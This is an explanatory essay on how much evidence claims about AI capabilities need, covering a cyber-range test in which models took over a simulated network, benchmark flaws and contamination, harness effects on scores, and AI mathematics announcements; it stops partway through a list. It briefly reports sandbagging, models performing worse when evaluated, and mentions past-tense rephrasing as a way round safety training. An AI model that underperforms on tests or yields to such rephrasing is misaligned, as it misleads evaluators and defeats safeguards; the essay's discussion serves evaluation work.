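# How much evidence to require for claims about AI capabilities and for acting on future harms

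## What a capability claim says, and the two ways of being wrong

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. Developers, buyers, journalists and governments all make claims about what these models can do. A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a particular task under stated conditions and with stated reliability. An absence claim is a statement that a system cannot do something, usually something dangerous.

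People disagree about both kinds of claim. They also disagree about whether to act now on harms that only later systems could cause, and they often confuse the two disagreements. Someone can doubt that today's models can do a thing and still want precautions, but people often take such doubt as opposition to precautions, and take support for precautions as belief in companies' latest announcements.

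Much of the vocabulary here comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the second edition of a survey that governments launched at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and recommends no policies.

### The parts of a capability claim

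In December 2026 there were grounds for saying something like "this model can hack a company". The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a closed network built for practice attacks. It imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

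The loose sentence leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to check or use it. The table adds the missing details, taken from AISI's post and two press accounts of the full results, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Part of the claim | What the Zero Energy test supplies |
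|---|---|
| Which system | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, without the cyber safeguards of the public versions |
| Which harness (the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions) | A computer with network access, no login credentials, internet off |
| What elicitation (the effort to draw out a model's best performance) | A median of 73.1 million tokens (fragments of words) per run for GPT-6.2 Astra; better software or a bigger budget might do more |
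| Which task | Administrator control of the research part of one small network, with automated protection running and no human defenders |
| What success rate | 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra; 11 of 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra |
| At what cost | A median of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra; $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra |
| With how much human help | None during the run |
| Compared with whom | GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, which failed every time |

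A fuller version of the claim would be less striking, but somebody could check it: with its safeguards off and no human help, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in one small simulated network in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. It started partly inside the network, and nobody was defending it.

AISI meant the models to start further out, but a misconfiguration gave them more access to internal systems. The runs are therefore weak evidence about whether the models can break in from outside, and Mathur rightly opens with the distinction between starting inside and breaking in. But his article, which appeared within a day of AISI's publication, also misdescribes the test conditions. It calls Zero Energy a "small, weakly defended company network" with stronger controls, although AISI had used the quoted words for an earlier and easier range.

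Numbers can mislead too. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The median run took three times as long, so five hours looks like a fast run rather than a typical one. The article also mentions that the range took five months to design, build and secure, but this doesn't show how long a skilled human attacker would need.

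Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* describes AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", as a simulated 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

What an AI system can be said to do depends heavily on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues report that in late 2025 the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 25 minutes. It was therefore fair to describe the same systems as able to do either two-hour or 25-minute tasks.

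Writers leave out elicitation more often than the other parts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim without it is only about one testing configuration. It cites work by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, in which changing the elicitation on certain tasks affected the results much more than changing the model version. If this is at all common, a score of 40% reflects the tester's effort as much as it reflects the model.

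### Ability, tendency, use and harm

Zero Energy addresses the question "Can the system do it?" within the conditions above. People often treat an answer to that question as an answer to three other questions.

A claim that a system can do something doesn't establish that it tends to do it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish capabilities, what a model can do, from propensities, how it usually behaves. AISI's testers gave the models a target and switched the safeguards off, so the runs don't show whether either model would attack a network unasked. Similarly, a model that refuses a harmful request has shown a tendency, but it may still be able to do what was asked. Researchers have got past safety training simply by putting the request in the past tense.

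Whether people can use the system to do harm depends on the people as well as the software. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. AISI did not measure how much uplift the Astra models would give a human attacker, but it did list obstacles that such an attacker would face outside the laboratory. Mathur quotes AISI on the safeguards and monitoring around public models, the need to gain a first foothold, and the security staff who may notice and respond.

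Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a competent criminal can do the same damage with free tools, the model's marginal risk is small however high its score. The idea is sound, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. A developer that compares each new model only with the last one may find a small increase every time, while the total increase since the first model grows large.

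A capability leads to harm only if someone has a motive to use it, there is a target worth attacking, and the defence fails. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. But counting such attacks doesn't show how many would have happened without AI, and tests on a test range with no real users or data can't show that either.

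### Why one success counts for more than many failures

A single genuine success establishes that something is possible. When Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, it showed that a model could do so, and the seven failed attempts don't change that. Anyone making such a claim still has to check that the success was real, with no hidden human help or leaked answer, and state the conditions under which it occurred.

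Showing that a model can do a task reliably takes more runs. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any true success rate above about 78%. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the use. Someone who can retry freely needs very little reliability, since at a 10% chance per attempt, twenty independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. An attacker who sets off an alarm on the first attempt can't keep retrying like this. AISI noted that The Last Ones did not penalize models for actions that would trigger alerts.

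Showing that a model lacks a capability takes much more evidence than showing that it has one. Suppose a model fails ten times out of ten. By the same arithmetic, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and a tester would need about 300 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 1%. Even those would cover only one wording of the task, one harness and one budget. Bengio and colleagues point out that performance depends heavily on the prompt and the particular test examples, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. They add that in experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. Testers of bridges and drugs do not face this problem. A serious claim that a model lacks a capability therefore needs a description of the search behind it, including who looked, with what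 tools and for how long.

An absence claim also goes out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy every time, but anyone who had generalised from Sol to "AI models" would have been wrong as soon as AISI ran the Astra models. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed "independently executing multi-day projects" among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. By December, AISI had recorded GPT-6 Astra working unaided for a median of 42.6 hours. That item now looks much less secure, although it is debatable whether a single narrow goal in a simulation amounts to a project, and machine hours are not human working days.

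### The two errors and who pays for them

A person can be wrong about what an AI system can do by believing in an ability the system lacks (a false positive) or by missing one it has (a false negative).

The first error, crediting a system with an ability it lacks, harms the people who rely on the system. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions, and in that setting the people harmed are patients. When the imagined ability is a dangerous one, the error instead burdens developers and users with rules that protect nobody.

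Missing a dangerous ability mostly harms third parties, such as customers whose records are stolen. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, because a company has less reason to prevent harm that falls on others. Missing a useful ability also does harm, but the harm is less visible, as when a defender doesn't find a software flaw that they could have found with it.

How much evidence to require for a claim depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and therefore on how the claim will be used. In the United States, for example, a judge can authorise a search on probable cause, while a jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The facts may be the same in both cases, but a mistaken search does less harm than a mistaken prison sentence.

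Let *p* be the probability that the ability exists, *F* the loss from preparing if it doesn't exist, and *M* the extra loss from not preparing if it does. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F* from preparing and *pM* from not preparing, so preparing has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Suppose a firm can spend £50,000 on precautions that would certainly prevent a £1 million break-in. Then *F* is £50,000, *M* is £950,000, and the firm should act once it thinks a break-in is more than 5% likely. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is ten elevenths, or about 91%. The formula assumes that the precaution works and that somebody can put numbers on *F* and *M*. That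 is feasible for a firm's own network, but for harms from systems that do not yet exist, most of the disagreement is over those numbers, as the later discussion of how strong the evidence must be shows.

### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

Better testing would reduce both errors, but performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap and give several causes. Many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, which is a problem of construct validity. Testers cannot foresee every use. Some faults also appear only in conversation with real users. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while scoring about as well on benchmarks as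 more reliable models.

The gap can run in either direction, so readers can't correct for it by always applying a discount. Bengio and colleagues say that tests often overstate practical usefulness, but also that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Both problems affect the Zero Energy result. AISI called it "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reports, because more effort might draw out more ability. But the range had no human defenders, older security patches and one protective feature switched off, all of which made it easier than some real targets. The result is therefore a floor for what the models can do on that range, but not for what they can do to a well-defended bank.

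Governments have started to pay for better tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, including the European Union, India and Singapore. But their work takes time, which leads to what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change faster than evidence about their risks emerges. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, or leave society exposed while they wait for conclusive data.

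In their account, two other facts make the dilemma harder. The best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Developers also already have some of the evidence from internal tests of their models, but often do not publish it.

### Doubting a claim and preparing anyway

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on digital security, combined doubt with preparation in its response to Zero Energy. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside AISI's results. The agency had helped to review the range's security design, so it was not a detached observer.

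Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh warning against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He added that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He then told organisations to take unneeded services off the internet, deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", and keep tested backups.

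This is consistent. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, so a firm with weaker defences has reason to worry even if the strongest claim is false. His advice, as he acknowledged, was old, and it also works against ordinary criminals. The money is therefore not wasted even if no AI system ever attacks the firm, so *F* in the formula is close to zero and a modest probability is enough to justify the spending. A more burdensome measure without that side benefit, such as a legal ban on releasing a model, would need a stronger case. Someone could also accept every figure in AISI's report and still oppose that ban because they think it would not stop the attackers.

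## Benchmark scores

Most claims about what AI models can do rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Anyone with access to the tasks and the model can repeat the test, so a score is easier to check than a company's description of its own product. But people usually want to know more than how a model did on the test, such as whether a model that scored 90% on programming problems can do a programmer's work.

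To get from the score to the work, a reader has to assume all of the following:

- The problems are a fair sample of the work, including its tedious and badly specified parts.
- The model did not meet the problems or their answers in its training data, which researchers call contamination.
- The scoring rule accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones.
- The harness is close to the one that the model will have in use.
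- Any people whose scores serve as a comparison are the people whose work is in question.
- The test has enough problems that luck doesn't explain the result.

Contamination makes a model look better than it is, while a faulty answer key usually makes it look worse. Some of the best-known benchmarks have had both problems at once.

### How well benchmarks measure what they name

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

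In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 2,189 using keywords, then to 522 using a language model. Then 29 experts removed the papers that didn't fit the review and answered a fixed list of questions about each of the rest.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
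|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Tasks taken only from whatever data were easy to get | 12.3% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Some evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

Where papers did define the ability they tested, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The shortage of statistics is the hardest fault to excuse, since calculating an uncertainty range takes almost no effort. The shortage of real tasks matters more to anyone who wants to know whether a model can do a job. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with large numbers, which are harder for language models.

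Their eight recommendations follow from these faults. Benchmark makers should define the ability they are testing, try to measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limitations of reusing old datasets. They should also check for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, study the mistakes that models make, and explain why the test is valid.

The reviewers applied this checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school maths. But models did much worse on new questions of the same kind, so contamination had probably raised their scores. The reviewers were less sure that GSM8K measures "logical reasoning" more broadly.

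The review has weak points. Two reviewers assessed the same paper in only 46 cases, and they agreed only moderately. The review also covers only papers from academic conferences, although companies and research organisations publish some influential benchmarks elsewhere.

### What it would take to show that a test is valid

Researchers disagree about what validity requires. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) defends an account that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. On this account, a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations between reasoning and other abilities, and a reasoning test is valid if its scores fit that network.

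A benchmark maker would therefore have to describe the network of related abilities before writing any questions. In the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben uses as his example, reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms. It correlates with working memory but has little to do with emotional intelligence. The maker would write a benchmark for each narrow task, check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task, and combine the results into a reasoning score. Across many models, that score should rise with memory scores but not with emotional intelligence scores. If the results don't fit, either the benchmark or the theory is wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

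In a rival account, Samuel Messick and Michael Kane judge validity by the argument that connects a score to a particular use. A firm that wants a model to prepare tax returns would have to write down each step from "90% on this test" to "fit to prepare our clients' returns" and find evidence for every step. It would need to know, for example, whether the questions resemble real returns and whether an accountant would catch the kinds of mistakes the model makes. The same benchmark could be valid for choosing between two models but not for deciding whether to do without the accountant.

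Freiesleben objects that this account explains too little about what the test measures. The objection is fair for a test of "reasoning" or "morality", but it matters less for a test on tax returns, because people already know what that work is.

The network account has its own problem when applied to AI models. Kearns (2025), who co-wrote the review, notes in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that a model's size strongly predicts its scores. Scores on quite different tests therefore tend to rise together, and the common ability that statisticians extract from them can be little more than a stand-in for size. Two reasoning benchmarks may then agree even if neither measures reasoning. Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates size from ability, and reports that it predicts scores on new benchmarks better than an existing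 method.

The argument that a benchmark score supports a particular use is the better guide for someone deciding whether to rely on a model or restrict it, because it requires them to state what they want the score for.

### Coding tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model gets a bug report and the project's code and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after engineers had filtered out faulty problems from an earlier version. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

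OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, working fixes failed the tests because they lacked a detail the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the problem description didn't mention.

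The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 had struggled with. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, barely above the best model's score.

Yet GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Contamination seems to be part of the reason. On one of these problems, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes, and the hidden tests required that detail. Thirty-one problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score. A gain of that size is therefore weak evidence of better programming, though this doesn't prove that the gain came from memory.

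OpenAI also had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes, and Google's model needed only a problem's identification number. OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model gained from this knowledge. OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, because it competes on these benchmarks, but it did report contamination in its own model. The research organisation Epoch AI has since labelled the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

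OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit in which AI agents investigated suspect tasks and a researcher made the final judgment found 200 broken tasks. A separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

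An 80.3% score means about 587 passes. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some of these may have been undeserved. On 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

The broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. If models had failed all 249 at the start and passed all of them at the end, that would account for 34 of the 57 percentage points. The other 23 would have come from tasks in which the engineers found no fault. Contamination may explain some of those, but OpenAI found less of it in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the models got much better at this kind of programming, though a score of 80.3% doesn't show that they can do four out of five real programming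 jobs.

### A wrong answer key and a small sample

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by professional mathematicians. A typical one takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take days. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the first version's 50 problems and removed 7.

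The list doesn't show how many of those 19 problems had wrong answers. If all of them did, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%, and the missing 38 points would not have been a sign of weakness.

FrontierMath grades only the final answer, which the model submits as a short piece of code. This makes scoring quick and objective, but it doesn't test whether the model can write proofs or choose problems worth solving. Contamination is also a concern, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI to keep those problems out of its training data, although this arrangement isn't evidence of cheating.

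OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. The corrected set has only 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points.

A model that solves 21 of the 43 problems scores 49%. The usual formula for the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share solved and *n* is the number of problems. Here it gives about 7.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 34% to 64%.

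This formula stops working for scores close to 100%. For 42 out of 43, it gives an interval of 93% to 102%, although no model can score above 100%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples and extreme scores, gives 88% to 99.6%. Epoch normally excludes the two public problems, but this makes little difference. It leaves a score of 40 out of 41, which also rounds to 98% and has a Wilson interval of 87% to 99.6%.

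A rival model that missed three of the 43 problems would score 93%, and nobody could confidently rank the two models on that evidence. Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the chance variation in which problems ended up on the test, as if Epoch had drawn them at random from a larger pool. It doesn't account for contamination or for errors that remain in the answer key.

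### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026.

The difference came from the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

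| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. Reasoning effort made a large difference on the Standard harness but almost none with the adapter. On the Standard harness, the low setting even did worse than "none", and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

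OpenAI had already seen the effect with an older model. No leading model got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. This is not unique to OpenAI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's earlier competition, identifies that year's main theme as programs that try an answer, check the feedback and try again. Some competitors built such loops around commercial models.

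Both Astra scores are correct. The lower one is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and the higher one is closer to what a customer can expect with OpenAI's memory features on. Many people mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the site's own launch coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

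### Compared with whom

ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. For each level, it took the median number of moves among those who finished. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels. This is evidence that Astra needs fewer moves than ordinary people who are new to the games, but not that it needs fewer than skilled puzzle-solvers.

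A model's percentile can change greatly with the group of people it is compared with, as GPT-4's did on the bar exam. OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in March 2023, said the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this percentile was close to the one GPT-4 gets when compared with people who took the February exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they tend to score lower than test takers in general.

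Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 but compared it with different groups of test takers. GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile of people who took the exam in July. He estimated that it scored at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers and the 48th percentile of people who passed. On the essays alone, it scored at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. He also questioned how the essays had been graded, which made the 298 itself uncertain.

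The claim that GPT-4 scored "better than 90% of test takers" suggested that it was better than most new lawyers. Testing that idea requires comparing it only with people who passed, and among them it scored slightly below the middle. The exam also covers only a small part of what lawyers do.

### Low scores go out of date

The errors discussed so far mostly involve reading too much into a high score. But people also cite low scores as evidence that AI lacks a capability, and such claims often become outdated within a year or two when they rest on benchmarks.

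*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition entry on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test made up of visual puzzles, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize wrongly expected that AI systems would keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could solve. By September, Astra was using about half as many moves per level as the human baseline.

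A low score is also weak evidence that a model can't do a task when the score is new. Sol scored 7.8% partly because the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and some models lost points on SWE-bench Verified for code that worked.

Rapid saturation of a benchmark doesn't show that the ability behind it has grown as fast as the score. Benchmark makers look for problems that current models fail, so low scores at launch are partly a result of that selection. Developers then work on whatever the popular benchmarks contain. Bean and colleagues warn that this produces methods suited to the test, even when everyone acts in good faith. Fast progress on benchmarks therefore refutes the claim that models would never solve those problems, but not the claim that solving them would prove little about other work.

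### Whether high scores add up to general intelligence

Some people go much further and conclude from high scores that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. Definitions of AGI vary, but most involve matching people across a very wide range of tasks. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues claimed that AGI had arrived in a 2026 essay in *Nature*, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus explains their argument that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, while benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions.

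The best evidence cited is a medical study in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, yet became unreliable after small changes to the test. If a model gets the right answer without the information it should need, the test is probably measuring something other than medical judgment.

Marcus and his co-authors also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people, including new photographs, but nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same ratings as people, but the models stayed confident when there was little evidence, while people tended to withhold judgment.

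This argument resembles a third account of validity, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, which holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists inside the test taker and causes the score. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because researchers have so far traced only narrow behaviours to particular parts of a model. People also credit each other with intelligence without inspecting anyone's brain. A defender of Chen can therefore reply that behaviour is good enough evidence, provided it is varied and the tasks are new.

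ARC-AGI-3 partly meets that condition, since players have to work out unfamiliar games for themselves. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

The economic part of Marcus's case is weaker. He and his co-authors cite 2023 studies of workplace tasks, which predate today's models. They also cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that is a forecast, and firms can be slow to adopt a tool that works well.

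Marcus and his co-authors are right that high scores don't establish general intelligence, but their evidence doesn't show that models lack it either. Most decisions don't depend on whether models have it. A firm that wants to replace its bookkeeper needs evidence about how well a model does bookkeeping, and a firm worried about hacking needs to know whether a model can get into its network. A model could do either without being generally intelligent.

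## Single achievements in mathematics and science

A benchmark score covers every problem on a list, including the ones the model failed. When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, outsiders often hear only about the success. The announcement is like a medical case report about one patient who recovered after an unusual treatment. The report can establish that the patient recovered, but not how often the treatment works.

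The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar complaint about AI mathematics in a 2026 lecture. As Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) summarise it in *FrontierMath Erdős*, companies announce their successes but not their failures, and they often leave unclear what the work cost, how much mathematicians helped and how much of the solution already existed. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems.

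These gaps suggest five questions to ask about any such result, in this order:

1. Is it correct?
2. Is it new?
3. What did people contribute?
4. How many attempts failed, and what did they all cost?
5. Can outsiders repeat it?

OpenAI made many of the best-known claims of 2025 and 2026, and each has a problem with a different item on the list.

### Whether the proof is correct

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which can take months. Lean, a programming language for proofs, offers a faster way. Someone writes the claim and its proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the earlier ones and a few basic assumptions. If the kernel accepts the proof, the claim as written in code is almost certainly true. Lean surely has some bugs, but in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare.

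A careless or dishonest author can still get around the check with code that assumes the result it is supposed to prove, changes a definition so that the claim becomes trivial, or switches the kernel off. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use Comparator, a tool that compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

No software can confirm that a formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system attempted 353 formal statements of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. It resolved nine statements, but these unambiguously settled only four problems. In one of the others, the word "density" had several possible meanings. The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

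OpenAI's largest release shows why machine checking is useful. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction in two dependent manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It also revised 14 others. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but other coverage credits outside experts.

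Those 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This figure includes only mistakes that somebody noticed within a few days, so it isn't an error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean verification.

Checking was still far from complete at the end of November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. That seems a fair estimate for the collection as a whole, but it doesn't justify relying on any particular unverified proof.

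The lack of a Lean proof is only weak evidence against a result, since writing one can take a lot of work. Formalizing one 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

### Whether the result is new

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website cataloguing these problems and later co-wrote *FrontierMath Erdős*, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

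A Lean check would not have caught this mistake, because a proof copied from an old journal can be correct. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, which is a different ability from solving open problems.

Many results fall between copying and invention. A model may combine known methods in a way nobody had tried, as mathematicians often do in their own research. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

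The unit distance problem was well known, and mathematicians had worked on it. The task is to find how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of dots on a plane. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that a regular grid is essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026, an OpenAI model used advanced number theory to find less symmetric patterns with many more such pairs, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* describes.

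There is good evidence that this result was new. Mathematicians had written many papers on the problem without settling it, and Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI seven months earlier, counts the solution among a few that he considers a watershed. Experts also rarely spend months building on a result they think is wrong or already known, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that followed from this result. In one of them, Bloom and three colleagues argue that another well-known conjecture is false for real numbers.

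### What people contributed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that such a singularity can form.

In OpenAI's proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The official problem allows such a force, so the proof, if correct, solves the problem. It doesn't show whether a fluid can break down in this way without an outside force.

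OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail to show where its staff stepped in:

- On 1 September, they heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones.
- They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows always stay smooth, and others to look for a disproof.
- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
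- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

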